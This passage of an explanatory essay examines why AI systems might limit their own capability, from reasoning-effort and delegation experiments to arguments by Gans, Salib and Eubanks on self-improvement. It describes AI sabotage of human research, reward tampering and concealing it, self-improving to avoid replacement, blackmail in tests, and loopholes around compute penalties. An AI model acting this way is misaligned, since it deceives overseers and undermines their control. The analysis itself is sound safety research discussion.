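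Many of these losses may be due to chance, because each model tried each programming or command-line task only once at each setting. In a follow-up with four runs per task, such losses were about as common as chance would produce. The evidence about cost is stronger. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the average cost of such programming tasks rose from $0.27 to $1.24.

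Turning reasoning off did not reliably save money either. On one set of tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 steps without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and it cost more than four times as much without reasoning. A system that drops an ability to save resources may therefore end up using more of them.

Users set the effort in these tests, but Sun and colleagues also let models choose it from a description of the task. The models' choices did not consistently do better than random ones. The argument for capability reduction assumes that a system can accurately predict how it would perform after a change, but these models couldn't reliably predict how much thinking a single task needed. However, a system considering a permanent change could test it first, which these models couldn't do.

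A simple rule chosen by the researchers did better. The model first tries the task at its lowest effort, and tries again at its highest only if it fails an outside check. With this rule, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 88.6% of the command-line tasks, compared with 83.0% at its highest effort, and cost 17.4% less. All eight models solved more of these tasks under the rule, though four of them also cost more. As in the chess calculation, starting with less makes sense because the system can go back. But the rule needs a reliable check, which many real tasks don't have.

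*Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026) also found that an AI agent did not always match its effort to the task. It sometimes reasoned too much, which took more time and tokens without a proportionate improvement in its results, and sometimes too little, which left its answers wrong or incomplete.

De Sabbata and colleagues tried to train models to balance accuracy against the length of their reasoning. They rewarded a model when its reasoning made the correct answer more likely and subtracted a small penalty for every token. With this training, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 averaged 63.5% on a scaled measure of accuracy and used 146 tokens per answer. A common method that rewarded only correct answers averaged 61.9% and 215 tokens. The new method also made the models cut more tokens on easy questions than on hard ones. The trained model decides how long to reason about each question,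 according to a trade-off that its designers set through the token penalty.

### Handing work to cheaper models

A capable system can also save resources by giving part of its work to a simpler one. *Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) presents software in which an advanced model leads a programming task and can pass smaller jobs, such as finding the relevant code or running tests, to a small model on the user's own computer. On 50 long programming tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 29 both with and without the small model. With the small model, the average cost of using GPT-6.1 Sol fell from $2.11 to $0.70 per task, or to about $0.81 if the user also had to pay for the small model.

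The small models could not have replaced GPT-6.1 Sol. Working alone on 30 of these long tasks, one solved five and the other, which is small enough to run on a laptop, solved none. But even the weaker one worked well as a helper, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 30 of the 50 tasks with it.

This depended on a short instruction in which Gu and Lin told the advanced model that its own steps were expensive and that it should delegate investigation and testing but change the code itself. Without the instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol solved only 22 tasks with the weaker helper. So the designers decided that cost mattered and which kinds of work to delegate, while the model decided which particular jobs to delegate and whether to trust the results.

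However, delegating to the stronger helper increased the median task time from 25 to 38 minutes. On programming tasks that the advanced model could finish alone in fewer than 25 steps, delegation increased the cost about one time in nine. The saving also depended on how the advanced model worked. Claude Opus 5.5, which plans more before acting and takes fewer steps, still cost 69% as much with a helper as without one.

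GPT-6.1 Sol kept all its abilities and could take over whenever a helper's report looked wrong. It saved money by using a simpler system as a tool, so it did not need to become simpler itself.

Other designers train the delegating model instead of just instructing it. *Uno-Orchestra* (2026) trains a model to divide a task into parts and choose another model for each. In *AOrchestra* (2026), a model chooses which others to call by balancing performance against cost. Its designers either train it on examples of expert decisions or have another model revise its instructions based on its performance and cost. In both systems, the model chooses its helpers, but it learned how to choose through a process its designers set up.

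## Other reasons a system might stay or become less capable

The imagined Deep Blue would drop its general ability to free computing power for its task. Other reasons have nothing to do with efficiency. A system might refuse to improve because it expected its successor to work against its goal, or it might ruin itself in pursuit of reward. It might also disable itself to win a negotiation, or have a goal that favors using less intelligence. Refusing an upgrade does not reduce a system's existing capability, and neither does deliberately underperforming on a test, which only conceals it.

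### Gans's model of an AI and its creations

Many people worry that they could not control an AI more powerful than themselves. The economist Joshua Gans argues in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018) that an AI would face the same problem with any more powerful AI it built.

His model starts from a "jungle economy", an idea from the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. In this economy, stronger people can take everything from weaker people without losing anything themselves, and nobody can form alliances. A paperclip maximizer that enters it will take everything if it is stronger than every person and can always turn more resources into more paperclips.

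Gans then supposes that the AI starts with no strength and has to spend resources to gain it. Suppose five people hold 10 tons of steel each, and each level of strength lets the AI rob one more of them, starting with the weakest. If a level takes 6 tons of steel, the AI gains 4 tons from each one, so it continues until it has taken everything. If a level takes 12 tons, it never starts. Even when a level takes only 6 tons, the AI has to get the first one free, because it starts with no steel.

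In Gans's terms, an agent that switches on an AI has a control problem when three conditions hold:

1. The agent and the AI have different interests.
2. The AI wants more resources than the agent, and everyone no stronger than the agent, hold between them.
3. The AI is stronger than the agent.

Two further assumptions lead to Gans's main result. A1 is that an AI can improve itself only by employing one or more other AIs with targeted goals. Gans defends it on the grounds that a machine built for one job should do that job better than a paperclip maker could. A2 is that gaining power requires abilities meant for gaining power. Together, they imply that a paperclip AI can become powerful only by switching on a specialist AI whose goal is power.

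The paperclip AI can foresee that such a specialist would use every resource it could get, including the paperclip AI's own steel, to gain more power, and that the paperclip AI would be too weak to stop it. Paperclip production would fall to zero, so the paperclip AI leaves the specialist switched off. It does switch on research AIs, for example to find a way to turn wood into paperclip material, because they have no strength and it can withhold resources from them. A research AI would not switch on a power-seeking AI either, for the same reason. Gans concludes that the paperclip AI would have to get its materials through voluntary trade, and that its existence would leave nobody worse off.

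This result holds only if the paperclip AI is nearly certain that a power-seeking AI would betray it. Suppose it can make 1,000 paperclips on its own, or a million if the power-seeking AI seizes resources and hands them over. If it maximizes the expected number of paperclips, it should take the gamble whenever the chance of loyalty is above one in 1,000. AIs with such open-ended goals, which people fear most, are also the most willing to accept those odds.

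Gans considers whether the paperclip AI could write better instructions than people can, and give the specialist the sole goal of seizing resources and handing them over. He answers that the specialist could never be sure it had finished, so it would keep running and gathering power in case the paperclip AI needed its help again or needed more power. He leaves another objection open. If an AI can improve without creating a separate agent, and its goals survive the change, A1 is false and the paperclip catastrophe is possible again.

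### Salib on the order in which abilities emerge

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) tries to reach a similar conclusion without Gans's assumptions. He accepts the usual case for fearing advanced AI, including the premise that alignment (getting a system to have the goals its maker wants) is hard, and points out that this case applies equally well when the maker is an AI.

Salib argues that the same reward can produce different goals. An AI could therefore fail to pass on its goals even if it trained its successor with exactly the same reward, an option that seems to give it an advantage over people. Suppose a paperclip AI was rewarded for making paperclips and learned to value bending metal into the right shape. Its successor might discover that casting paperclips in molds is faster, and learn to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but the original would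 consider this a waste of metal. The original can't simply copy its goal into the successor, because that goal is spread across billions of parameters that nobody yet knows how to read.

The CoinRun character that ran past the coin had learned the wrong goal in a similar way. Salib cites another program, which earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each one. In training, there were always more chests than keys. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

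Whether an AI would hold back from self-improvement depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the risk this poses to its goals, and aligning an improved version with those goals. Salib examines all six possible orders.

| First ability | Second ability | Third ability | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving itself | Recognizing the risk | Aligning a successor | Improves for a while, then pauses |
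| Improving itself | Aligning a successor | Recognizing the risk | Improves without a pause |
| Recognizing the risk | Improving itself | Aligning a successor | Waits until it can align a successor |
| Recognizing the risk | Aligning a successor | Improving itself | Waits until it has both other abilities |
| Aligning a successor | Either of the others | The remaining one | Improves as soon as it can |

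He expects AI to acquire easier abilities before harder ones, which would make the third row the most likely. Most people can understand why a more capable AI might be dangerous, few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. He also argues that deliberate self-improvement requires all the abilities needed to recognize the risk, plus expert knowledge of machine learning.

If alignment turned out to be easier than improving AI, as in the last two rows, an AI might never have to pause. But Salib thinks this would be good news, because people can already improve AI and would probably solve alignment soon too.

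Salib's ranking is least secure for improvement by trial and error. The coding agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, can improve without thinking about what their descendants will value. Salib accepts that outside selection could improve AI by luck, but expects it to be less reliable than deliberate research. If selection worked well enough for long enough, the system would reach the pause in the first row only after becoming very capable.

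### Improvements that leave goals alone

Salib's argument applies to changes that might alter a system's goals, and critics have replied that many useful improvements probably wouldn't do so. For example, a system could move to faster processors, run more copies of itself or build a better model of the world. As Jebari and Lundborg argued, better beliefs do not by themselves create new desires. A system might far exceed human ability through such changes alone.

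Salib answers that a very large gain in speed could require a project as conspicuous as building a chip factory, which people might notice and stop. He also suggests that a mind running many times faster would approach problems differently and could develop new priorities. He points out that training usually rewards a system for what it does itself, which matters if the system considers making copies. If it had learned to maximize the metal it personally bends, each copy would compete with it for the same metal.

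These answers show that the changes carry some risk, but not that the risk would usually outweigh the benefit. A system that could make payments could rent computers instead of building a factory, and it could have each copy delete itself after one task. It could also make small changes and keep a backup of its earlier version. But the backup would help only if something other than the changed system decided when to restore it, because a system with new goals would have no reason to bring back the old ones.

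Critics also argue that the systems most likely to hold back from building a more capable successor would be the ones people have least reason to fear. A system that wanted only paperclips might go ahead because it could test a successor by counting the paperclips it made, while a system that cared about everything people value might hold back because its successor would be much harder to check. However, a goal that is simple to describe may still be hard to find inside a trained network, and a successor could make paperclips during the test while having a different goal.

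Competition can make self-improvement worthwhile for a system even when it might change the system's goals. Suppose a system expects to achieve 60% of what it wants if it stays as it is. An improved version would achieve all of it if its goals stayed the same and none of it if they changed. The system should improve only if it has more than a 60% chance of keeping its goals. Now suppose there is also a 50% chance that its developers will replace it with a model that has other goals, unless it improves first. Staying as it is would then achieve only 30% on average, so the system should improve if it has more than a 30% chance of keeping its goals.

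Salib answers that AI systems could agree not to improve themselves. They might be able to show one another their code, which would make promises easier to trust, and exact copies could predict each other's choices. At first, very few systems would be able to improve themselves, so fewer would have to agree.

People would still be building new models, however. Salib suggests that AI systems might therefore obstruct human researchers by corrupting their data, adding bugs to their code or producing false results. He presents this as a way AI might save people from creating a dangerous superintelligence. But AI systems that did this would already be deceiving people and overriding their decisions on a large scale.

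### AI research in 2026

Salib predicted that once AI reached roughly human level, progress would level off for a time, "at least if AIs have their way." Events at Anthropic partly test this prediction, because its Claude models now do much of the work of developing their successors.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its software by May 2026. In an open-ended project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, two human researchers spent about a week and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected results. Claude agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work. People chose the problem and how to score it, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

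Anthropic also tested Claude's judgment on 129 occasions when a human researcher had taken a wrong turn. Another copy of Claude judged whether the model's suggested next step was better than the researcher's. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 suggested a better step 51% of the time, and by April 2026 a newer model did so 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when people did badly, the figures show improvement over time but don't show that Claude was the better researcher.

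In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a way to track how much of this research AI does. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news article on the results, reports that Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counted as leading a task if it did most of the work while a person gave high-level directions and supervised. It collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. For the estimate, Claude models rated how far AI had automated about 15,000 tasks from the company's July records.

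METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). According to a summary by Globaia, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and it attributes about 80% of the speedup to AI. Outsiders can't fully check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

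These figures don't show a plateau, but they don't quite refute Salib, because his prediction is about systems that decide for themselves whether to improve, and people still direct this research. He warned that people could waste the chance of a pause by pushing AI beyond human level themselves.

The figures do weaken one step of his argument. Salib expected a system that understood the risk to hold back, and he noted that even GPT-4 could explain the risk. Much more capable models now lead a quarter of Anthropic's research on AI. One explanation is that a model can understand a risk without acting on it, just as Mythos 5 could state that its attack would harm a real person and then continue. Another is that these models have no lasting goals that a successor could work against, in which case Salib's reasoning may be correct but not apply to them. Researchers could test this by training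 a goal into a model and asking it to help train a successor with a conflicting goal.

People are making the proposals for restraint. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that AI must not improve itself without human oversight. He was responding to Jakub Pachocki, his counterpart at OpenAI, who had proposed common limits that no company would cross until it could better understand and monitor its models. Pachocki's proposal closely resembles the pause that Salib expected AI systems to choose for themselves.

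### A robot that rewards itself

Intelligence could also undermine itself by giving a system control over its own reward. In *Is Intelligence Self-Limiting?*, Eubanks (2012) imagines an asteroid-mining robot called 0x2A. An internal signal, something like joy, rewards it for mining more and better ore while using less energy and suffering less damage. The robot can redesign itself, and at first it does so to mine more.

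As the mining AI becomes more intelligent, it finds loopholes that produce the same joy for less ore. Eventually it learns to write false values into the system that calculates its reward, so it gets the joy without mining. It then keeps removing parts of itself until nothing that works is left.

Eubanks reasons that an intelligent system will satisfy its motives in the simplest way, and that changing the signal is simpler than changing the world. He compares the robot to people who use artificial sweeteners or drugs to get a reward without what the reward evolved to encourage. He conjectures that every increase in intelligence brings some chance of this collapse, which would limit how intelligent a system can stay. If the chance were 5% per upgrade, a system would have about a 36% chance of surviving 20 upgrades.

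The usual reply is that the robot's behavior depends on what it values. A robot that valued ore in the world would predict that falsifying its reward signal would end the mining, so it would leave the signal alone. Similarly, most parents would refuse a pill that made them believe their children were safe while leaving the children in danger. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, which judges changes by its present goal, would refuse such a change for the same reason.

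Training with rewards doesn't guarantee either kind of robot, because a system may come to value the reward, the task or something that accompanied both. Salib adds that developers will discard systems that visibly tamper with their rewards early in training. This should make such systems less common, though it could favor those that hide their tampering.

A robot that valued only the reward signal might still keep its abilities. Suppose the signal can't go above 10 units a day. If the robot removes its abilities and its owners scrap it after 30 days, it collects 300 units. If it keeps enough ability to avoid being scrapped for 3,000 days, it collects 30,000. A robot that cares about future reward therefore has the same reason to survive as Omohundro's chess robot. The harmless collapse in Eubanks's story requires a robot that cares only about its present state or fails to foresee what its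 owners will do.

Eubanks acknowledges that his argument is far from a proof. He accepts that a system's strong caution against changing itself could prevent the collapse, but thinks it would also prevent rapid self-improvement. However, if the caution covered only the reward system, the robot could still give itself better drills or a faster processor.

### Giving up an ability to make a commitment

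Efficiency rarely gives a system reason to erase an ability it could store, but bargaining can. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling showed that having fewer options can strengthen someone's position if the other side knows about it.

In one of his examples, two parachutists have landed some distance apart and need to meet, but neither wants to walk. One of them announces by radio that his transmitter works but his receiver doesn't, so he will wait where he is. The other can't argue with him and has to walk. A parachutist whose receiver worked could therefore gain by breaking it.

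The philosopher Derek Parfit applied the idea to rationality in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to kill his children unless he opens his safe. Opening it may not save them, because the robber might kill the whole family to avoid being identified. The man takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a short time. He says he loves his children and asks the robber to kill them. Threats no longer influence him, so the robber would gain nothing by carrying them out and does best to flee. Parfit concludes that it can be rational to make oneself irrational for a while.

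An AI agent that manages a company's money could protect itself against threats more simply by deleting its ability to make large payments without a day's delay, and announcing that it had done so. This would be less convenient, but a criminal would gain little by threatening it.

Giving up abilities could also solve the problem of promises that Fearon and Powell described. In the earlier dispute over 100 units of electricity a year, people attacked because the AI's chance of winning a war was about to rise from 0.2 to 0.9. The AI could expect 10 units a year from that war, or 100 over the decade. Suppose it could destroy the abilities that were making it stronger, so that its chance would rise only to 0.25. From the second year on, it could expect 0.25 × 100 − 10 = 15 units a year by fighting, so people would have to leave it at least that much. Even if it got nothing in the first year,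 it would have 9 × 15 = 135 units over the decade, 35 more than from the war. People would also be better off than if they attacked.

The AI would not want to weaken itself too far. If its chance of winning fell to 0.05, it would expect to lose more than it gained by fighting, so people could demand all the electricity.

The commitment works only if people can confirm that the AI has lost the ability. An AI that deletes its hacking skills but hides a copy on another computer hasn't committed itself to anything, and it is very hard to prove that no such copy exists. A stored copy made dropping an ability much more attractive when the aim was efficiency, but here the AI gains only if it can't get the ability back.

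The AI might also be able to secure the agreement without losing any ability, by verifiably making promise-keeping a final goal, as Bostrom suggests. But people can't yet read a trained model's goals reliably, whereas they can see whether someone has physically destroyed a set of computers. Commitment is therefore the clearest reason for an AI to give up ability permanently, but only in a conflict where each side can check what the other has given up.

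### Goals that favor less intelligence

Some goals give a system a more direct reason to become less capable. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AIs with the same goal, where the weaker one might destroy itself so that the stronger one could take control. Suppose both want the world to have as many vaccines as possible, and they share a fixed number of computers. If the stronger AI can design three vaccines with the computing power the weaker AI needs to design one, the weaker AI serves its goal best by handing over its share of the computers.

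The AI would not have to destroy itself if it could still be useful for smaller jobs, as the small models in Gu and Lin's tests were. It would also need good evidence that the two goals were the same. An AI that wanted to design as many vaccines as possible itself would have no reason to step aside.

Current models do not reliably defer in this way. Most of the models that Lynch and colleagues tested resorted to blackmail even when they read in the emails that their successor would have the same priorities.

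Designers could also build in a preference for using less intelligence. *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to be as unintelligent as possible, but such a system would do little useful work. *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie*, a LessWrong post, proposes a more practical version, in which the AI has to solve a problem but is penalized for the computing it uses.

In the post's example, the AI must plan how to collect 10,080 paperclips. An AI that maximized its chance of success might make itself thousands of times more intelligent than a person to find a plan with a 99.99% chance of working. Under the proposal, the AI instead looks for a plan with at least a 90% chance in as little time as possible, and a separate system that only makes predictions judges whether a plan meets that threshold. If one plan takes an hour to find and has a 92% chance, while another takes 50 hours and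 has a 99.99% chance, the AI chooses the first. It has no reason to improve itself unless the improvement saves more time than it takes.

Usually this would lead the AI to leave abilities unused rather than lose them. De Sabbata and colleagues' penalty on every token has a similar effect on a small scale, making a model reason more briefly without removing its ability to reason at length. The AI would delete an ability only if keeping it slowed the search for a plan and deleting it took less time than it saved.

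The post acknowledges that the quickest plan might be to run a slightly altered copy of the AI that has no penalty on computing, which would be a serious loophole. The AI could write that plan in a minute, and the copy could then use any amount of computing power. The penalty limits the thinking that goes into a plan but not the power of whatever the plan sets in motion. The post suggests also penalizing complicated plans and keeping the AI from seeing its own code, but does not claim that this would make the design safe. Commenters added that the plan an AI finds fastest need not be the safest, and that the predictor might seek more computing power to improve its predictions.
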